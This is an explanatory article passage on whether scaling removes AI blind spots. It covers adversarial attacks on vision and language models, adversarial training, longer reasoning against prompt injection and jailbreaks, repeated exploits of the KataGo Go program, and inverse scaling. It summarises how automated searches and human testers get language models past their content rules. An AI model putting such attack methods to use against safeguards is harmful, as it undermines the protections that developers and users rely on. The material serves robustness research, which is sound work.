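The reason matters more for inputs that nobody has collected yet. If CLIP could recognise objects in any style, we could expect it to cope with a new one. If it depends on examples, its accuracy of about 40% on renditions is a poor guide to how it would handle a new style, and the 17.8% it scored without renditions in its training data is a better one. Similarly, if a hospital buys a new kind of scanner whose images aren't on the web, a model's high score on a public test of unusual images may reveal little about how well it will read the scanner's images.

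Some of the missing data can't be collected in advance. No quantity of flight records from before 2020 would have shown an airline how a pandemic affects delays. Until new records accumulate, a model that relies on having seen similar cases will fail, possibly when its users most need a good forecast.

The distinction also affects what developers should do. If generalisation improves with scale, they can wait for a larger model. If the gains come mainly from training data that covers more kinds of input, they have to find out what is missing, which is hard, and then add it, which the experiments with renditions suggest may be fairly easy.

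## Does size alone make a model harder to fool on purpose?

An adversary chooses inputs to make a particular model fail, whereas the sketches and distorted photographs in the last section were not chosen that way. Researchers imitate adversaries with attacks, which are automated searches for a change to an input that makes a model answer wrongly without changing the right answer. They usually report the attack success rate, the percentage of inputs that a model gets right before the search and wrong after it.

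Larger models are fooled less often by alterations that aren't tailored to them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images altered with the same masks, distortions and changes of style. On average, the alterations' success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters, and 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training images. These figures partly measure the same effect, because the larger models had usually been trained on more images.

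A search that adapts to the model is far more damaging. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". An ordinary network labels 94.8% of the test images correctly, but none of them once a search can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

### Larger language models without a defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of size and adversarial training. Gleave, who argued that searches will keep finding blind spots, is a co-author. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, whose developers have published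 less about its training.

The researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks, each with two possible answers: spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. They then ran automated searches for a short string of text that would change the model's answer when added to the input.

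Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word lengths. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

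The small models' lack of ability doesn't explain these results. Even the smallest Pythia model got 98% of the spam task right before the attack, and the attack's success rate counts only inputs that the model had gotten right beforehand.

Howe and colleagues found that size did help consistently on a seventh task, in which the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. But those versions had already been through safety training, and the researchers think the larger models learned more from it.

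Later results are just as mixed. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), one kind of search for attacks needed 19.8 times as much computation against the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version, but another kind needed only 2.7 times as much. The larger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run, so if most of the computation went to running the model, the first search needed somewhat more steps and the second needed fewer. In *JailBound* (2026), a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three families. Deployed models resist most attempts to get past their safeguards, but sustained automated search still succeeds. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the newest of three Anthropic models was the least robust.

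These results are evidence against the idea that scale alone will stop attackers. They are weaker evidence on whether blind spots move, because Howe and colleagues measured how often searches succeeded, not whether the strings that fooled a small model also fooled a large one.

### More searching finds more failures

Attack success depended much more predictably on how long the search ran. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

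ρ/(1 − ρ) = C · κ^a

where

- ρ is the probability that the attack succeeds, so the left side is the odds of success;
- κ is the computation the attacker spends;
- C and a are positive constants, fitted separately for each model and task.

Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 times the computation, the odds rise tenfold and the attack succeeds about 9% of the time. Another factor of 100 brings the success rate to about 50%, another brings it to about 91%, and further searching would keep raising it.

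Attacking a larger model takes more computation, if only because every step of the search runs the model. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues also measured the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used in the model's initial training. By that measure, larger models were usually still harder to attack, and extra computation often helped the attacker less against them. There were exceptions, including one search that improved faster against larger models on the spam task.

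### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the models to resist the search. In each round they attacked some training examples, added 200 of the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size, while accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady or improved.

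This defence took little computation compared with the initial training. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's initial training computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the initial training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, as Gleave's critic had predicted when he argued that better learners need fewer corrections. But finding each example and training on it takes more computation in a large model, so larger models needed more computation overall. Adversarial training also didn't widen their lead in robustness, because models of different sizes improved at similar rates.

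Larger models did hold up better when the attack changed. The models had trained against text added at the end of the input. When the search put its text nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it put the text at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Scale therefore seems to widen the range of attacks a defence covers, but in these experiments the range was still narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues saw a similar limit in image classifiers trained on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The classifiers coped with new mask shapes but not with new colours.

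### The balance of attack and defence

If both sides can buy better results with more computation, the outcome depends on who gets more for it. Howe and colleagues estimated this in three steps:

1. They saved a copy of each model after every round of adversarial training and added up the computation spent so far, both on finding misleading examples and on training with them.
2. They attacked each copy and worked out how much computation per input the search needed to reach a 2% success rate, interpolating between steps of the search.
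3. They plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, with one line for each model size.

A straight line on such a plot means that

A ∝ D^s

where

- A is the computation an attacker needs per input for a 2% success rate;
- D is the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training;
- s is the slope of the line.

If the slope s is 1 and both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%. If s is less than 1, the attacker gains. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. The slope was below 1 at every model size.

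The balance between attack and defence shifted toward the defender as models grew. If that trend continues, a large enough model would take more resources to attack than to defend. Defenders would have to reach that point by using larger models, because training the same model for longer shifts the balance toward the attacker.

That is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the comparison had 11.6 billion parameters, and the tasks had only two possible answers. The defender also knew which search to train against. When Howe and colleagues measured the balance with a different search, or with text in a different place, the slope was worse for the defender. On the other hand, they tested only one defence. They point out that companies also use filters and other safeguards, and that more efficient ways of finding training examples might change the slope.

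The slope compares how quickly the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much each uses in total. A defender does adversarial training once to protect every input, while an attacker must run a new attack for each input. But an attacker may need only one success, and many attackers can work at the same time. A slope above 1 would show that attacking a model was becoming harder relative to defending it, but not that the model was safe.

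### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

Image researchers have been combining scale with adversarial training for longer. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, RobustBench lists a well-known 2018 network at 44.0% accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a network that raised the record to 73.7%.

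They wanted to know whether enough scale would solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more for each experiment. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They then fitted the kind of scaling law used for language models, but made the data term and the floor also depend on how realistic the generated images were.

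The law led to better networks. It implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size scored about a point higher with the same training computation. A larger network trained on 500 million samples set the new record.

The law also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

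To find out why the ceiling was so low, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network, and got many of them wrong too. If they would have been right about every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. One image labeled "horse" had changed so much that people disagreed with the label. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few viewers (the three researchers and GPT-4) could identify the original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. If an altered image now looks like a deer, a network that calls it a deer has arguably made no mistake.

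This weakens the claim that a gap remains, but only in part:

| Images counted | Best network | People, on average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% | 16.8 points |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.5% | 96.5% | 17.0 points |

Removing the invalid images shrinks the gap between the network's score and a perfect score from 26 points to about 20, but hardly changes the gap between the network and people. The predicted ceiling is therefore poor evidence that networks must always keep blind spots, since people have nearly the same ceiling. The network's 17-point shortfall from that ceiling is better evidence of a real weakness.

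Even that figure probably overstates how well people do. The search was for images that fooled the network, and nobody searched as thoroughly for images that would fool the three researchers. Their answers also helped decide which images counted as valid, and this raises their score on those images. Three people from one team are also a very small sample.

The record has barely improved since. As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.7% network first. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scored 75.3% against the standard attack but only 73.1% against a stronger one. All the CIFAR-10 entries in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) date from 2024 or earlier, so the pause may reflect a loss of interest as much as a hard limit.

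Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of exactly the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. Howe and colleagues saw no such drop in their language models, though the tasks were mostly easy.

Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a network with about a billion parameters on roughly five billion examples. The network was 71% accurate under attack, more than 10 points better than earlier networks, though attacks could change the images only half as much as on CIFAR-10. These gains, too, came from scaling up adversarial training. That fits the law of robustness, under which size is necessary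 but not sufficient.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI thought that scaling up initial training had done little or nothing for robustness, so they tried scaling up test-time reasoning instead. They varied how much computation two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could use on each answer, with no adversarial training for the tasks.

Longer reasoning worked well against attacks on tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage containing misleading text that the attacker had found by search. More searching raised the attacker's success rate, but for any fixed amount of searching, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions.

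People were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. Doubling the number of attempts is a real improvement, but one person can still easily make 23.

Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it did little when the rule itself was unclear. For example, if a model may give general information but not help with wrongdoing, an attacker can search for a request that falls between the two. Zaremba and colleagues found that such searches succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. They attribute this to disagreement over what counts as a violation, which was common even among human graders.

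In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests.

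Wu and colleagues also found a case of inverse scaling, where more reasoning made things worse. If outsiders can read a model's reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something private. If the chance of a slip is one in 10,000 at each token, the chance of at least one slip is about 1% in 100 tokens and about 80% in 16,000. When they checked R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning for planted instructions, the share of cases with none fell from about 90% to under 20% as the model reasoned longer. The final answer could still be fine when the reasoning contained planted instructions, so the harm depends on who sees the reasoning, or on whether the model can act while it reasons.

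Altered images are another weak point. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that a version of o1 that accepts images still failed on 39% of a set of altered pictures at its highest level of reasoning, compared with 46% at the start. They suspected that a model can't reason its way out of an attack if it has misperceived the image in the first place. To test this, they asked five models to classify 200 pictures before and after alteration, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

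| Model | Adversarial training | Gain from reasoning, original pictures | Gain from reasoning, altered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 12.5 points | 6.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 10.5 points | 11.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None reported | 10.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None reported | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |

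Only the two models with adversarial training gained as much on altered pictures as on the originals. The two largest models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, made no statistically significant gain on altered pictures, so size didn't make up for the missing training. With only 200 pictures, though, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is six pictures.

A second experiment showed a much larger difference. The LLaVA models don't reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues gave them more to process by repeating a correct description of the picture up to five times in the prompt. They counted how many steps a search needed to force a wrong answer. The number rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with the most. When the search could make only smaller changes, the model with light adversarial training also improved, from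 18.8 steps to 27.2.

They also tested a 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5 built for long reasoning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning per picture made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part of the network that processes images.

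## When a known weakness is patched, does it close or move? The evidence from Go

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training protected language models well against the attack used in training, but much less when the attack text appeared in a new place. Testing whether repairs eventually close a weakness requires many rounds of attack and repair on one system. Researchers have come closest to this with KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. They found a way to beat it in 2022, its creator David Wu trained it to resist that attack, and by 2024 they had beaten the repaired program several more times.

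A known weakness in a Go AI ought to be easy to patch. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and even novices can learn to defend against the main attack on it.

### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. If a group encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, the opponent can't fill both and the group is permanently safe. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it first, so many fights depend on which side has more liberties.

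Most groups have ends, like the branches of a tree. Occasionally a group connects back to itself, forming a ring around enemy stones. The rules treat a ring like any other group.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a board, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both:

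1. It starts from the current board and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning from that position.
3. The search uses the estimate to update its rating of the moves that led there.

Each repetition is called a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo plays the move that came out best. More visits mean more test-time reasoning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that without search, the strongest network of 2022 was about as good as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much better than any human.

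KataGo played millions of games against itself, and its network learned from them to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

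The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, it found a different weakness:

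1. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it's too late.

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

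The ring attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a search that would take over an hour for each move on a high-end home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness rather than playing better Go.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose to any opponent. Players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

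### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings. He later added positions that online players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the latest network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, and it still won by capturing rings, taking 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

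Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested attacks on later KataGo networks. By December 2023 KataGo had trained against ring attacks for a year, but a further-trained ring adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary found an attack without rings, which they call the gift attack. This adversary trained with 6% of the computation KataGo had used, and won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider KataGo superhuman.

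The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays two stones where the adversary can capture them. Normally it could then take one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that the superko rule forbids this. Capturing the two stones also saves a group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise certainly die. In a sample game on the project's website, under *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo makes this mistake at move 344 and still seems to be winning, then makes it again on the other side of the board at move 366 and loses.

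Tseng and colleagues told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack had stopped working entirely at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to build a larger, more elongated ring. This adversary won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

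### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training, because he wanted to preserve its strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues devoted a much larger share to fixing the weakness. Starting from the 2022 network, they had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the ring adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated the whole process nine times.

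In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary's total training took 26% as much computation as KataGo's.

An outside attacker wouldn't have had access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the final version alone. One leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It lures KataGo into building a ring with loose connections, then threatens to cut one of them. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the loose stones, but it protects the connection instead and loses the ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary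 passes several times at the start of the game, for reasons the researchers can't fully explain. Its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

The training weakened the network in ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. Wu's much lighter repairs don't seem to have held KataGo back, since its official networks kept getting stronger.

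### Replacing the network

KataGo's convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that it might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best professionals when it uses 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

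The original ring adversary, which had never played this program before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring. So convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid the weakness.

The table lists the main adversaries. The last column gives the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a share of the computation used to train its target.

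| Target | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Share of target's training computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no ring training | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Modified ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
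| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small diamond | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with loose stones | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring after stalling | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

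The 10% in the first row is Tseng and colleagues' estimate. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated 14%. The vision transformer's figure is so high because the transformer trained for only a short time. The extra training that adapted the ring adversary to it took about 73% as much computation as the transformer's own training.

### What moved and what stayed

All but one of the new attacks in the table use rings. The ring attacks look nearly the same to a person, and anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest. KataGo's network learned to handle each ring it trained on but often failed when the shape inside the ring changed. Whether the weakness stayed or moved therefore depends partly on how we group the failures. A person would count them as one blind spot that never fully closed, but the network seems to have many separate ones.

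The count of ring attacks may also exaggerate how much stayed the same. Most of the new adversaries started as copies of an earlier ring adversary, so further training was likely to produce more ring attacks. Only two, the gift adversary and the one with loose stones, started from a version that hadn't discovered rings. One found a new kind of weakness, and the other found rings anyway. Two searches are too few to estimate how many other weaknesses KataGo has.

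A better test is to try each new attack on the program as it was before the repair. If repairs only move a weakness, the new attack should fail on the older version, but it usually works. The larger-ring adversary, which trained against the May 2024 network, won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the ring adversary trained for that network. The last adversary from the nine rounds also beat the versions from all the earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues found the original ring attack only after they had fixed the passing mistake, but it worked just as well with that fix switched off.

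The gift weakness may have existed before the repair. When Wu gave older networks the positions that the gift attack creates, they misjudged those positions too. The adversary did poorly against older networks, which could suggest that the weakness had moved, but Wu thinks the adversary had become specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions. If he is right, the researchers found an existing weakness only when they searched from a different starting point.

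The same difficulty affects an earlier result that seems to show weaknesses moving. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that beat the strongest network of 2022 didn't work well against a much earlier one, and that an attack on the earlier one failed against later ones. They suggest that networks at different stages of training have their own vulnerabilities. This may be right, but an adversary can also fail because the other network plays differently and never reaches the positions the attack depends on. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give both networks the same positions, as Wu did with the gift attack.

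### Why self-play misses rings

In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu described how KataGo might misjudge a ring-shaped group. He thinks the network learns to count liberties and eyes along a group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network keeps going around and counts the same liberties two, three or four times. It then rates the ring as very safe, even though the ring may be about to be captured.

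According to Wu, this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the ring often survives. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the network to learn a harder method, as the long-tail model would predict for a rarely needed skill.

Ring fights are rare, but they come in many forms. Wu lists some features that can vary: the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how big, how solidly its stones connect, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give about 59,000 kinds of ring fight. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn the general pattern. Too little of that learning carries over to rings. Wu thinks an adversary tends to settle on the first one or two gaps it finds,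 so we can't infer much from the particular kind of ring it uses.

Wu's explanation of the gift attack is similar. The superko rule almost never changes which move is best, and the shape the adversary sets up is usually harmless in real games. When he changed the version of the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The network is told which moves the rule forbids, but it seems to have learned to ignore the rule in a shape where the rule occasionally decides the game.

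Self-play may make such gaps harder to discover. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, its opponent uses the same network and is unlikely to attack the ring, so the mistake doesn't lose the game. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause now that they have ruled out convolution as the only cause. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods from poker and the board game Stratego that aim for strategies no opponent can exploit.

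However, a network trained without self-play can have the same weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. They had it play the original adversary from positions that already contained a ring, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples in the training data may matter more than where the games come from. This network was also much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may just reflect poor play.

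### How far the weakness has closed

Repairs clearly work against attacks KataGo has been trained on. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to train adversaries as to train KataGo to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Finding those attacks would take most of the computation, unless the program also learned to generalise from one kind of ring to another.

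Repaired versions of KataGo also do better against new attacks. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against the unrepaired network, while the best new attack on each repaired version won between 47% and 75%. Extra search also helps the repaired versions more. The adversary with loose stones learned to beat the final version at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired network, but it stopped improving before it could win regularly at 4,096. The original adversary quickly went on to win at high visit counts.

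Search helps most when a mistake's consequences are only a few moves away. Wu notes that the gift mistake plays out in two or three moves, so a moderate search can find it. A ring, by contrast, can be doomed long before the adversary captures it. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the larger-ring adversary keeps plenty of liberties on the stones surrounding the ring, so that KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger in time.

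The compute needed for an attack hasn't risen steadily, though. After each of Wu's first two rounds of repair, adapting an existing ring adversary to the new network took over 1,000 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a chip used for training AI). Adapting one to the May 2024 network took only 293, less than 1% of what KataGo's own training had used, and produced a higher win rate. Tseng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a slower training schedule and bad luck in the previous attempt. An attacker who can reuse old adversaries therefore needs far less compute than the table implies.

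Pelrine's results were just as uneven. Pelrine failed more than 20 times to copy the ring attack with the fixed inner shape before winning at 512 visits. With the larger ring, Pelrine beat the same December 2023 network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine at one visit but failed at 256 and 512.

Ju and colleagues report a more encouraging result from changing the network's design. When they alternated convolutional and transformer layers, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%, and the network also played better overall. But they used 24 fixed starting positions and didn't train a new adversary against the network. An attack designed for it may succeed far more than 24% of the time, since the vision transformer also did well against the original adversary until Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further.

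None of the repaired programs met Tseng and colleagues' standard of avoiding mistakes that an ordinary human player wouldn't make. Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases" in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 news article that Scientific American republished.

### KataGo's newest networks

These experiments mainly test repairs and leave the effect of scale largely open. In May 2024 KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them because their software would have needed extra work. In 2026 KataGo added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same computation. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. The earlier vision transformer is a poor guide to how they would do, because it had only about 1% as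 much training as the May 2024 network.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in July 2026, apparently without using an exploit. He won the match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as 강 (2026) reported in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*. KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each move, and 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a steady contest over territory. Neither article mentions an exploit.

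## Do larger models make new mistakes, or the same ones as other models?

To check whether KataGo's weakness had moved, Tseng and colleagues tried new attacks on older versions of the program. Researchers can run a similar check for ordinary mistakes by giving a small model and a large one the same questions. If scale moves blind spots, the large model should answer many questions wrong that the small one gets right.

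### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022, looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 winning tasks and suggests four causes:

- The model relies on what it has memorised instead of the prompt. Told to treat π as 462, for example, it still gives 3 as the first digit.
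- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- It does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" weren't there.
- It picks up a misleading pattern from the worked examples in the prompt.

Only models with some ability can fail in these ways, since a model that has never memorised the value of π can't be misled by it. Scaling can therefore create failures as well as remove them.

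Many of these failures went away at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. A likely reason for the U-shape is that mid-sized models are just capable enough to do the easier task, while the largest can distinguish it from the intended one. With a single worked example in the prompt, accuracy levelled off or turned upwards on every task where it had kept falling. But even when accuracy turned upwards, the largest model still scored below the small ones on some tasks.

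The contest doesn't show how common such failures are, because the entrants were searching for them.

### Counting flips in vision-language models

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling on standard tests instead. They gave 29,386 questions about images to each of 19 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The models came from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) and ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters.

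They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question:

1. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right.
2. They subtracted the number that only the larger model got right.
3. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the difference was at least 5 and the type had at least 20 questions.

They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of the comparisons, and by at least 5 questions in nearly half. These are some of the largest reversals (B stands for billions of parameters):

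| Task | Models compared | Questions | Only the smaller right | Only the larger right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the missing piece of a picture | Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B | 150 | 45 | 9 |
| Say which way the camera moved | Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B | 133 | 38 | 8 |
| Find the real photograph among four | InternVL3.5 2B and 30B | 132 | 30 | 0 |
| Recognise a landmark | InternVL3.5 1B and 2B | 400 | 55 | 26 |
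| Basic economic principles | Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 71 | 31 | 3 |

The larger model seems to have really lost ability on the missing-piece task. The 4B model got 84% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing, while the 30B model got 60%. The 30B model correctly answered 9 of the 24 items the 4B model had failed, but it failed the other 15 and 45 new ones. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 50 new failures, so the actual number is about 90% of that. The equivalent figure was 30% when Yan and colleagues retrained an image classifier. The difference is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because guessing between two options changes many of the items a model fails.

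Other cases are harder to interpret. When Saxena and colleagues reran the camera task, the 8B model scored 52%, about what guessing would give, and the 32B model scored 24%. Always choosing the opposite of the larger model's answer would score 76%, so that model must be picking up something about the movement and getting the direction backwards, perhaps because objects in the picture shift left when the camera moves right. On the photograph task, the 2B model also scored at chance, while the 30B model chose a fake nearly every time. These are new systematic errors, but the smaller models couldn't do the tasks either.

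### How many of the reversals are real

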